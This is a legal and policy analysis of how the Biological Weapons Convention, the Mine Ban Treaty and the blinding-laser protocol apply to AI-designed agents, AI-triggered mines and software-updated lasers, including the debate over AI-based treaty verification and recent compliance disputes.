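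The members have confirmed this reading more than once. After their 2006 declaration on artificially created agents, they declared in 2011 that Article I covers advances in the life sciences and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention", a phrase broad enough to include computer science. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) also cites the treaty secretariat's 2022 compilation of past understandings, which mentions the components of agents as well. The paper concludes that the treaty governs synthetic DNA and RNA, which customers can order from companies. It also relies on the doctrine that generic words can change meaning over time, though the doctrine is hardly necessary to the argument about agents.

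A genetic sequence stored on a computer is not a biological agent. But a state laboratory that used an AI model to choose an agent for war would arguably have started developing that agent, which Article I also forbids. Because a file contains no quantity of the agent, the case would depend on the type of agent and on evidence of purpose, such as the instructions the scientists gave the model.

Two papers on NTI's website disagree about whether the definition of biological weapons should change. *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that a definition based on intent can adapt to future technology. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a competition that NTI sponsored, argues that technology is outpacing the definition, which should expand to cover harm to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats". The first paper seems right about agents designed with AI, but covering an attack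 that involves no agent or toxin would require new text.

### A sprayer guided by AI

Paragraph 2 uses a design test but omits the words "specifically" and "directly", which narrow the chemical treaty's rules on devices and equipment. Its test is therefore looser than the chemical treaty's.

The difference matters for a farm drone whose software can follow a crowd as well as a row of vines. If a state's engineers added the crowd-following function so that the drone could spread a disease, the drone falls under paragraph 2 even if it still sprays vines, because they designed it to use an agent for hostile purposes. If the manufacturer added the function for filming crowds, the drone stays outside paragraph 2 even when an army later fills its tank with germs, though the germs themselves would fall under paragraph 1.

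As with the chemical drone, the hostile function may exist only in software that can be deleted in seconds. The biological treaty suits this case better than the chemical one, because Article II lets a state either destroy prohibited items or divert them to peaceful purposes. A state could therefore comply by deleting the software and returning the drone to the vineyard, though nobody would check whether it had kept a copy.

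### Whether a design model is "equipment"

Suppose a defence ministry holds a model that its scientists trained to propose biological agents for use as weapons. None of the members' declarations described above mentions software, so whether the ban covers the model has to be decided from the treaty's text.

Several arguments favour calling the model equipment. Like the chemical treaty, the biological treaty uses the generic word "equipment" and has unlimited duration, so the word's meaning may have grown to include software. The preamble states the aim of excluding "completely the possibility" of biological weapons, and the 2011 declaration extends Article I to relevant work in other sciences. The biological treaty also lacks the detailed rules on destruction that suggest the chemical treaty's drafters had hardware in mind.

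The main argument against counting an AI design model as equipment under the ban is that paragraph 2 of Article I covers equipment designed to *use* agents, and a design model only helps to invent them. Article X, on peaceful cooperation, refers to equipment "for the processing, use or production" of agents, so the narrower wording in Article I looks deliberate. As quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), Article X also lists equipment separately from "scientific and technological information", and a model file is at least as close to information as to a machine. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that sensitive capabilities now move as digital information and remote services, and that the treaty's language has not kept up.

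The argument from "use" seems stronger because it holds even if "equipment" can include software. Under that argument, a model that only proposes agents would fall outside paragraph 2, even if its makers had hostile aims. Software that a state writes to control the release of an agent is different because it is part of using the agent. Ordinary biology models, which companies and universities build for medicine, also fall outside because nobody designed them for hostile purposes.

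The ministry's project is still illegal. Article I forbids it to develop the agents, and training a model to find them is hard to describe as anything but development. The model would be evidence of the breach, though it is not itself a prohibited object.

### What the label changes under Articles III and IV

Whether an AI model counts as equipment matters most when it is transferred. Article III bars a state from transferring anything specified in Article I "to any recipient whatsoever", and from assisting, encouraging or inducing "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire such things.

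If the ministry's model is equipment, handing it to anyone breaches the transfer rule, and publishing it online probably does too. If it isn't, only the rule on assistance applies, and that rule doesn't mention private recipients. Giving the model to another state's weapons programme would breach Article III either way, but giving it to an armed group would clearly do so only if the model is equipment. The chemical treaty has no such gap, because it forbids states to assist "anyone". The UN Security Council closed most of the gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which forbids every state to support non-state actors that seek biological weapons.

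Article IV requires each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development or acquisition of biological weapons on its territory or under its control. If a hostile design model counts as equipment, the state has to ban private possession of it. If it doesn't, the state must still stop people from developing agents with it, but has more choice about how. Alexanian and colleagues make a similar argument about synthetic DNA: states should have suppliers screen customers and the sequences they order, and the treaty's members should declare such screening consistent with the treaty. A government could justify identity checks for users of a powerful design tool in the same way.

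According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), no binding verification regime exists for DNA synthesis or access to models. The European Union requires testing and incident reporting for the riskiest general-purpose models but partly exempts those that developers release openly, even though open release can leave nobody able to enforce safeguards.

A government that restricts access will also face objections under Article X, which requires members to avoid hampering peaceful research and trade. Review conferences have called for effective export controls, but have also said members should not use Article III to limit transfers for peaceful purposes. Importing and exporting countries have argued for decades about how to balance the two.

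### Why nobody can check

Article I covers so much because it depends on purpose, but outsiders can rarely see a laboratory's purpose. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that some experts think true verification may be impossible because the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon. Software makes verification harder because files are easy to copy and hide.

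Governments tried to build a checking system. In 1991 the members set up an expert group to examine possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024), and negotiations on a legally binding protocol followed. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999) produced a draft with about 45 pages on declarations and a chapter on a new organisation. The headings on lists of agents, equipment and thresholds were still in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States refused to support the protocol.

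Instead, the treaty has a secretariat, set up in 2006, with three permanent posts and a fourth that lasts until 2027. Since 1987, members have also been asked to report each year on such things as laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefence work and disease outbreaks, but in practice these reports are voluntary. In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) count 60 of 189 members that reported every year from 2020 and 35 that had never reported by mid-2025. They attribute the gaps mostly to a lack of staff and continuity, and less to political resistance. Even a complete set of reports would contain only what each government chose to declare.

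Members that suspect a breach can request consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but they have rarely done either. In 1997 Cuba requested a consultative meeting, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest, but the meeting did not resolve the accusation. In 2022 Russia used both routes to accuse the United States and Ukraine of breaches at laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*, from the US military academy at West Point, describes the allegations as false. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself. The largest known breach, the Soviet weapons programme, came to light through defectors and a Russian admission in 1992, without any finding under the treaty.

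### The proposal to verify with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised most specialists after two decades of American resistance to verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel, and American diplomats later invited other countries to join the initiative.

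The United States has given few details. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a long-time observer of the treaty's meetings, describes an American event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested there that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his remarks, without linking it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper.

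Smith and colleagues give two main reasons for doubt. First, the available data, such as scientific papers, social media posts and genetic databases, are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful and hostile research often look the same. Second, the convention has no body that could assess an AI system's findings, hear a government's objections or act on the result, so the findings could deepen disputes.

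Suppose that 10,000 laboratories work with dangerous germs and five of them hide weapons work. An AI system that caught all five but wrongly flagged one per cent of the others would produce about 105 alerts, 100 of them false. Inspectors could work out which alerts were real, but the treaty has no inspectors, and a better model would only reduce the number of false alerts.

Supporters reply that AI need not make any decisions. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends using it to support off-site analysis, partly because governments are reluctant to let foreigners into laboratories that hold commercial secrets. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* argues for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit and people supervise. Fluegel concedes that AI will not solve verification but sees the speech as a political opportunity. Washington could, for instance,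 supply AI tools to poorer members for research and for their annual reports. That would address the staff shortages behind many missing reports but do little to expose a government that lies in its reports.

Smith and colleagues found that AI verification had not moved beyond exploratory discussion under the treaty by March 2026. In August, the American delegation's questions about verification reportedly concerned the words "legally-binding". As far as the public record shows, the proposal has been announced but no design has been published as of December 2026.

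### The working group's last session

Any institution that could act on an AI system's alerts would have to come from the working group that the members created in 2022 to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block its report. The October 2025 draft proposed another group to develop verification measures, possibly binding ones, and consider on-site checks and mandatory declarations. It would report to a review conference due in 2032. The draft also included a standing mechanism to review new science. The biological treaty has no scientific advisers, unlike the OPCW, whose advisers' working group on AI reported in 2026. The proposed mechanism would be a natural place to consider whether a design model counts as equipment.

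The working group failed to finish in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because no government is bound by any part until all of them accept the whole. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, expected agreement in December but warned that without it "the whole process risks imploding".

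The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message that day that AI was making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, and that the treaty had no way to verify compliance. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, noted in August that individual delegates were wondering whether another forum might work better, and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons in war, so a design model intended for hostile purposes or a hidden laboratory would not breach it until somebody used the resulting weapon.

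## Deciding whether a mine that identifies its target is a banned mine

Whether the Mine Ban Treaty covers a weapon depends first on what sets it off, whereas the chemical and biological treaties depend mostly on what a substance is intended for. If a camera and a neural network fire the weapon only when they recognise a soldier, its maker can argue that the software set it off, rather than the soldier, and that it is no longer a mine under the treaty.

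Article 1 of the treaty, reprinted by the US National Academies, bars members from using anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring them. Building a prototype can therefore be a breach, so a defence ministry needs to decide whether a mine is banned before it builds anything.

### Two definitions of an anti-personnel mine

The Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground and to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or a vehicle. A mine is anti-personnel if it is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and will incapacitate, injure or kill at least one person.

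Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1996 revision of older rules on mines and booby-traps, defines an anti-personnel mine slightly differently, as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches it. The protocol restricts these mines without banning them, and its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which joined the ban.

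Suppose a mine's network fires at lorries and also at soldiers on foot. The Mine Ban Treaty's definition is not limited to a weapon's main function, so firing at the soldiers is enough to make it an anti-personnel mine. A government bound only by the protocol, which covers mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, could answer that this mine is primarily for lorries. Germany and several other states have formally recorded a narrower reading, in which "primarily" excludes only vehicle mines fitted with anti-tampering devices. The Mine Ban Treaty, drafted a year after the protocol, omits "primarily" and deals with those devices in a separate sentence, so the difference in wording looks deliberate.

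The treaty's definition doesn't depend on who made the weapon. In a paper for the treaty's review conference in Oslo, the ICRC notes that the negotiators rejected a proposal to mention improvised mines because they thought the text already covered them. A soldier who wires a hobby camera and a free recognition model to a grenade can therefore make an anti-personnel mine as the treaty defines it.

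### A munition that an operator fires

The American Claymore is a mine that throws hundreds of steel balls in one direction. If a soldier puts one beside a track, watches through a camera and presses a switch when an enemy patrol appears, the mine is *command-detonated*. The ban doesn't cover it because a person's presence doesn't explode it. The treaty contains no separate exception for command-detonated weapons. An ICRC guide to the treaty draws the same contrast between weapons that somebody must aim and fire and mines that are "victim" actuated.

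If the soldier connects the same case to a tripwire, it becomes an anti-personnel mine. The case itself has not changed, so an inspector who found it in a warehouse could not classify it without knowing which fuses and instructions the army issues with it.

Amended Protocol II uses the term "other devices" for hand-placed munitions that people set off manually, by remote control or with a timer. A command-detonated munition therefore still comes under the protocol's rules against attacking civilians and against indiscriminate use.

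AI can reduce the operator's role by degrees. It might only alert the operator, who then looks at the picture and decides whether to fire. It might recommend firing to an operator who approves nearly every recommendation within a second. In both cases the operator's command still sets off the explosion, even if the operator is careless. But a munition that fires unless somebody objects within ten seconds will explode even if everyone in the control room is asleep. The operator can veto the explosion but doesn't command it, so the better reading is that the munition is victim-activated.

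The US Army faced a similar problem with Spider, a networked munition it developed in the 2000s. A tripwire alerted an operator, who decided whether to fire, but the original design included a "battlefield override" that let the tripwires fire its grenades directly. Campaigners objected that the override made Spider a victim-activated mine, and the Army later dropped it.

### The same munition with a network in place of the operator

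A neural network could replace the Claymore's operator, monitoring the track and firing the munition when its score for "soldier" passes a threshold.

A mine that identifies its target is arguably not a mine, because a person's presence alone doesn't detonate it. A hundred villagers may walk past safely before a soldier appears, and the weapon selects the soldier as a target before it explodes, as a human watching would have done. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, describes a tripwire mine as either off or on, with no ability to select a target, so a weapon that does select might seem to belong to another category.

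A soldier's presence still sets off a munition that identifies its target. The words "presence" and "proximity" show that the treaty's drafters expected sensors as well as pressure plates, and older magnetic and seismic fuses already compare a signal with a threshold before they fire. A neural network uses a more elaborate threshold. Its makers decide in advance which people will set off the munition, much as the makers of a pressure plate decide how heavy a footstep must be. An autonomous weapon can also still be a mine. Sauer attributes a crude form of autonomy to anti-tank mines that use sensors to select targets, and still calls them mines.

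The second argument seems clearly stronger, because a human operator is outside the munition and can refuse to fire, while the network is part of the munition that the victim walks up to. The AI Claymore is therefore *covered as it stands*.

A classifier that never makes a mistake about civilians would not change this, because the definition refers to "a person" and a soldier is a person. A government could appeal to the treaty's purpose, since the preamble cites the principle that armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants, but the preamble also cites the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers. The treaty bans anti-personnel mines even inside a fenced military zone that no civilian can enter. During the 1997 negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for the self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packs together with its anti-tank mines,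 and the other states refused. The drafters therefore knew of mines with technical safeguards for civilians and chose to ban them. An interpreter can use the treaty's purpose to choose between meanings of "person", but not to limit the word to civilians.

The classifier's labels could also matter because the treaty does not define "vehicle". Soldiers in Ukraine often attack on motorcycles. A mine whose network responds only to motorcycles would seem to fall outside the ban, although it would kill riders who are as exposed as people on foot.

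A classifier that identifies the mine's target is more useful under Amended Protocol II, which lets armies use anti-personnel mines on certain conditions. A mine that reliably spares civilians is easier to reconcile with the protocol's rule against indiscriminate use, though it must still meet the limits on how long it stays dangerous.

### Anti-vehicle mines and the PARM example

The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover mines designed to be set off by a vehicle "as opposed to a person". Sauer, a political scientist at the German armed forces' university in Munich, argues that AI would make anti-vehicle mines safer for civilians and easier to reconcile with the law of war. His example is the Panzerabwehrrichtmine (PARM), a German anti-tank mine that uses 1980s technology.

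The PARM mine stands on a tripod beside the road and fires an armour-piercing warhead into the side of a passing tank. Its trigger is a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road. Pressure on the cable changes how much light gets through. A car doesn't weigh enough to set off the mine, but a tank sets it off by compressing the cable or breaking it with its tracks. PARM switches itself off after a set period, but nobody can switch it off from a distance. Sauer points out that a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might press hard enough on one spot to set off the mine.

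He then imagines a successor that its operators could turn on and off over an encrypted radio network. Its target might be the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. A thermal camera and a machine-learning model would compare a vehicle's size, tracks, turret, outline, heat and exhaust with those of a T-72. A microphone would check the sound, and the cable would check the weight. The mine would fire only if every check matched.

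Existing anti-tank mines already select and attack targets without a human, and states accept this. The argument is therefore that AI would give a mine more information for a decision it already makes, and that the radio link would let people intervene afterwards. Sauer measures human control by whether operators can foresee what the weapon will do, take back control of it and answer for the result, and the imagined mine does better than the old one on all three.

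Two of his legal statements need correcting, though neither undermines his argument. He writes that the treaty leaves out anti-vehicle mines only if they lack anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tampers with the mine. But under the text that Mine Action Review reprints, anti-vehicle mines with these devices "are not considered anti-personnel mines as a result of being so equipped". He also writes that PARM is compatible with the treaty because it shuts down automatically, but the treaty doesn't require automatic shutdown. PARM falls outside the ban because a vehicle sets it off, and the imagined successor would fall outside it for the same reason.

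The comparison with the old PARM also assumes that an army would use both mines in the same places. A commander who trusts the new mine might leave it armed beside a road that civilians still use, where they would never have left the old one. Total harm could then rise even though each mine made fewer mistakes. Recognising a type of tank also doesn't show whose tank it is. Ukraine and Russia both operate T-72s, so friendly crews would depend on the radio link.

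Requiring every check to agree also makes the mine miss more real targets. Russian crews in Ukraine have welded metal sheds over their tanks, which hide the turret and change the outline. An army whose mines missed those tanks would be under pressure to loosen the checks, which would bring back some of the errors they were meant to prevent.

Sauer raises several technical problems himself. An enemy might poison the training data, or manipulate what the sensors receive so that the mine fires at a minivan. He asks whether a mine that relies on computer vision should keep the cable as a fallback against such attacks. He also asks whether the mine should disable itself when it loses contact with its operators. If it does, the enemy can clear a path with a radio jammer, but if it stays active, then just as the fighting starts it is no longer under the control that justified the design.

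### How low the error rate would have to be

Sauer asks whether engineers should accept a false alarm once in a million cases or once in ten million, but does not answer. The answer depends heavily on the traffic past the mine.

Suppose that 5,000 civilian vehicles a day pass a mine that stays armed for 120 days, making 600,000 passes in all. With an error rate of one in a million per pass, the mine has about a 45 per cent chance of detonating by mistake during that time. An error rate of one in ten million reduces the chance to about 6 per cent. On a farm track with 50 civilian vehicles a day, even the less accurate mine would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of detonating by mistake over the same period.

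The very low error rates calculated for combined sensors assume that the checks fail independently, and real checks do not. If four independent checks were each wrong once in 32 passes, all four would be wrong together only about once in a million. But a tracked excavator is heavy, hot and loud, and it has a rotating cab on top, so it could cause checks of weight, heat, sound and shape to fail together.

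Testing error rates this low takes a lot of data. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million passes without an error. Showing that it is below one in ten million takes about 30 million. Engineers could collect this data without explosives by putting the sensors beside ordinary roads. A hundred sets of sensors on roads with 5,000 vehicles a day would record three million passes in six days. But summer traffic near a German test site may look little like a column of refugees on tractors in the snow, and these tests would not measure what a clever enemy could do to the sensors.

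Neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor Amended Protocol II sets a maximum error rate for recognising targets. A mine that wrongly fires at a van remains an anti-vehicle mine under both, because a vehicle set it off. The army that laid it may still have broken the general law of war.

### Fuses that a person can set off by accident

A network that sometimes fires at pedestrians revives an old dispute over whether the treaty bans anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off by accident. Some of these mines have tripwires, or tilt rods that explode the mine when bent, and a farmer walking through long grass can set off either. Others have anti-handling devices so sensitive that an accidental knock can set them off. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has argued since the 1997 negotiations that the ban can cover such mines, a position set out in Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling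 Devices*.

The campaign's argument is strongest for anti-handling devices, which the treaty defines as devices that activate when somebody tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine". A device that goes off after an accidental knock doesn't meet this definition, so the treaty's exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices doesn't cover a mine fitted with one. Several governments, including those of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have resisted dealing with anti-vehicle mines under the treaty. Separate talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in 2006 without a new protocol on these mines. The treaty's members have therefore never agreed on an interpretation.

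AI can strengthen a manufacturer's claim that its mine is designed for vehicles. A tripwire cannot tell a person from a vehicle, so it is hard to show that its maker designed it for vehicles "as opposed to" people. A network trained to reject pedestrians is designed to make that distinction. If the manufacturer's test reports show that the mine still fires at one pedestrian in 10,000, it is unsettled whether that known error is part of the design, as it is for the laser turret that learned to aim at drivers' eyes.

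An anti-handling device could also use the camera. Suppose the mine explodes when its network detects a person within two metres, on the assumption that the person probably means to disarm it. The treaty's exemption for anti-handling devices would not apply, because it covers devices that respond to an attempt to tamper, and this one would respond to anyone who came close, including a lost child. The mine would be an anti-personnel mine because a person's proximity explodes it.

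### An armed drone waiting on the ground

Both armies in Ukraine land small explosive drones beside roads and leave them there until a target passes. If a pilot watches through the camera and decides when to take off, the drone is command-detonated, like the Claymore with a switch. The case is difficult when a sensor activates the drone, its neural network recognises a soldier, and it takes off and hits him with nobody involved.

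A drone with a built-in warhead is a munition in any ordinary sense, while a reusable drone that drops grenades and flies home is better described as a carrier of munitions. The main argument against calling the waiting drone a mine is that its makers designed it to fly, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine as a munition "designed to be placed" on or near the ground. Being able to land in a field does not obviously meet that definition, since a helicopter can do the same.

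Flight alone doesn't settle whether a weapon is a mine, however. PARM's warhead leaves its tripod and flies across the road, yet Sauer and everyone else call PARM a mine. The drone, unlike PARM, can follow its target for kilometres, but the treaty sets no distance beyond which a weapon stops being a mine. A drone that explodes where it sits when a soldier approaches is much closer to a mine, especially if its maker gave it legs, a low-power sleep mode and a motion sensor for that purpose.

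Amended Protocol II defines a mine slightly more broadly. In the copy at the National Security Archive, a mine is a munition "placed" on or near the ground, rather than one "designed" to be placed there. Any explosive drone left on the ground meets that element, whatever its makers planned. To count as a mine, the drone must also be designed to explode because of a person or vehicle, which rules out a standard racing drone with a warhead taped to it.

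An army might buy ordinary attack drones and later install software that makes them wait and attack by themselves. Under the treaty's text, the army would argue that an update is not a new act of design. Canada's act, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, would be harder to avoid because it also covers altered mines, although the drone would still have to be a mine. The Mine Ban Treaty probably covers a purpose-built drone that explodes where it sits, and probably does not cover an ordinary drone that takes off to chase people. For designs in between, the members would need to agree on how to interpret the treaty. A drone that isn't a mine would still be subject to the general law of war and any rules that come out of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

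### How long a mine may stay dangerous

Armies outside the ban can use AI mines against soldiers, but Amended Protocol II limits how long the mines may work. For anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that disables it, so that after 120 days no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless they are in a marked, fenced area that troops monitor.

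In a field of 10,000 scattered mines, up to 1,000 may therefore still be there after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120 days. Deminers can't tell from a distance which ones still work, so they have to treat all 1,000 as live.

A mine that runs a neural network can meet the back-up requirement fairly easily, since the protocol accepts a battery that runs down permanently. The mine could fail the requirement if an engineer added a solar panel or kept a mechanical fuse that works without power. The simple cable that Sauer suggests as a fallback could have the same effect if it could fire the mine after the computer had stopped working.

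The numerical limits do not apply to anti-vehicle mines. For those that are scattered, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". It sets no fixed time limit for a hand-placed mine like PARM, so the automatic shutdown was the designers' choice.

Both sides in the war in Ukraine now also lay mines with small drones. Under the protocol, mines "dropped from an aircraft" count as remotely delivered. An unmanned aircraft is an aircraft in the ordinary sense, so the 30-day and 120-day limits should apply. Ukraine belongs to both the protocol and the ban.

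### Ukraine's reported AI mine

The closest thing to a real test case is poorly documented. *Ukraine Develops AI-Powered Autonomous Landmines Capable of Target Discrimination*, a May 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, describes mines that would tell civilians, children and combatants apart and decide whether to explode. It attributes the project to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, labels the entry as AI-generated. No ministry document, official statement or named manufacturer behind it has surfaced in English or Ukrainian. The entry is therefore only weak evidence that the project exists, and it provides no evidence that the mines work.

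If the description is right, the ban covers the mine however well it protects children, because a mine that explodes when it recognises a combatant is designed to be set off by a person's presence. Ukraine would breach the ban just by developing the mine if the ban still binds it, which Ukraine disputes.

### Who is still bound, and what happens after a breach

In July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. Withdrawing would not have released it during the war, because a state that is in an armed conflict when the six-month notice period ends remains bound until the conflict ends. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaigners' annual survey, calls the attempted suspension unlawful under the treaty.

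Ukraine's best legal argument is that a state may sometimes suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only for changes that the parties did not foresee. The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty clearly foresaw war, since they wrote a rule on withdrawing during one, and the ban applies "under any circumstances". The campaigners therefore have a much stronger argument, but no court has ruled on it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Landmine Monitor found Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

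The five states near Russia that have left the treaty, from Finland to Poland, withdrew as it permits, citing regional security. Lebanon has joined, and the treaty now has 162 members, down from 166 at the end of 2025. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to produce millions of anti-personnel mines. All five states remain bound by Amended Protocol II, including its limits on self-destruction.

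The United States never joined the ban, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth revoked a 2022 policy that had confined American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. The protocol still applies to American mines.

Recorded casualties are also rising. Landmine Monitor 2026 counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded munitions in 2025, up from the 6,279 that UN News (2025) reported for 2024. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) says 84 per cent were civilians and that improvised mines are adding to the contamination. Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602. Besides Russia, Ukraine and Myanmar, the survey found new use of anti-personnel mines by North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in 12 countries.

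Of the five governments, only Ukraine's has joined the ban. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the members can vote to send a fact-finding mission. Thailand started this procedure against Cambodia in 2025 after mines injured Thai soldiers near the border. No meeting of the members has decided whether a munition with a classifier is an anti-personnel mine.

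The ban may have more practical effect on suppliers. Like the chemical treaty, it forbids members to assist anyone in doing what it prohibits, and it requires them to enforce the ban with criminal penalties. Germany is still a member, so if a German company trained a network to recognise soldiers for a Polish anti-personnel mine, Poland would be free to buy the network, but the company could face prosecution at home.

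## Judging lasers and cluster munitions by what they were designed to do

The bans on blinding lasers and on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, both depend mainly on what a weapon's makers designed it to do. AI could bring a lawful laser under the first ban through a software update that turns it into a blinding weapon, and it can take an artillery shell out of the second by improving the shell's sensor.

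### What the laser protocol bans

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), also known as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions. The ban covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind corrective lenses, so it protects a soldier wearing glasses but not one looking through binoculars. Article 1 also forbids members to transfer such weapons. The protocol does not forbid them to develop, make or store the weapons, whereas the mine ban forbids storing mines.

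Article 2 requires armies to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people with any military laser, including by training their forces. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, meaning visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read a letter that a person with normal sight can read from 200 feet. Acuity is measured "using both eyes" under the protocol, so a soldier who loses sight in only one eye does not meet the definition.

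### A counter-drone laser before and after an update

Suppose an army owns a laser that burns through small drones. A camera follows each drone, and a neural network picks the point to heat, which might be the battery, a rotor arm or the drone's own camera. This laser is lawful because its makers built it to destroy aircraft, and burning out the camera counts as use against optical equipment.

A laser beam that misses the drone may hit a pilot or a villager in the eye. Article 3 would treat the injury as incidental, but the army must still have taken precautions. One precaution is software that blocks the shot when it detects an aircraft or a person behind the drone. Once such software works, an army that switches it off will struggle to show that it took all feasible precautions. AI can therefore increase the precautions an army must take without changing the laser's legal category.

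Now suppose the manufacturer sends an update that makes the laser search for lenses, such as those in sniper scopes and periscopes, which reflect light back towards its source. The updated laser is probably still lawful, even if its makers expect it to blind snipers, because an eye behind a magnifying scope does not have "unenhanced vision". This seems to conflict with the protocol's humanitarian aim, since the scope gathers more light into the eye and makes the injury worse. The makers would also have to check whether the network had learned to target spectacles or bare eyes. Both reflect light, which is why flash photographs show red pupils. If the laser locked onto bare eyes in trials and the makers released it anyway, it is unsettled whether that known effect of the trained software would count as part of the laser's design.

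An update that tracks faces brings the laser closer to the ban, but the ability to find a face proves little about what the weapon was designed to do, because the safety check that holds fire when somebody is behind the drone may need the same ability. Two versions of the laser could run the same network and differ only in one instruction, which makes the beam either avoid faces or aim at them. If the laser aims at faces to destroy sight, blinding is one of its combat functions, even if it is used nearly all the time to shoot down drones.

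The manufacturer could reply that it built the update to kill or burn people, which the protocol does not forbid. The power settings would help test that claim. The eye's lens concentrates visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can still destroy sight. If the software fires at faces from so far away that the beam could injure only eyes, the manufacturer's only plausible purpose is blinding.

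The laser most plausibly becomes a blinding weapon when the army installs the update that makes it aim at eyes, because it cannot do so before then. Installing the update does not breach the protocol, which forbids only use and transfer. But Article 1 forbids armies to use the weapon whatever the target. Read literally, it would stop the army from firing the updated laser even at drones until somebody removed the blinding function.

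Exporting the updated laser would clearly be a transfer. If a company instead sends the update to a laser that a foreign army already owns, the company's government could argue that nobody has transferred a laser weapon, because a file is not one. It makes more sense to treat the update as the last step in supplying the weapon, since the army ends up with what Article 1 forbids members to supply. The members have not settled the question.

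As with other trained software, most of the evidence would be outside the weapon. An investigator would most want to see the rule that turns a detected face into an aim point and the table of power settings by distance. Trials on mannequins with light meters in their eye sockets would be strong evidence that the laser was designed to blind, though engineers might also use them to test a safety check.

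Injuries can also be evidence of how a laser was meant to be used. In 1997 the CIA wrote that Iraqi lasers had caused more than 4,000 documented eye casualties among Iranian soldiers in the war of the 1980s, and took the number as a sign that Iraq had used some lasers specifically to injure people. Thousands of casualties supported that inference, but one or two would be much weaker evidence, because a laser that missed a drone could cause the same injuries.

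### Lasers in service and alleged breaches

Dazzlers are lasers that soldiers and police use to temporarily overwhelm people's sight, for instance to stop a driver at a checkpoint. Lasrick's *How Governments Are Getting Around the UN's Ban On Blinding Laser Weapons*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, reports their use in Afghanistan and warns that a beam bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can permanently injure eyes at 50. The physics supports this warning, because a beam that spreads evenly with distance is 36 times as intense at 50 metres as at 300.

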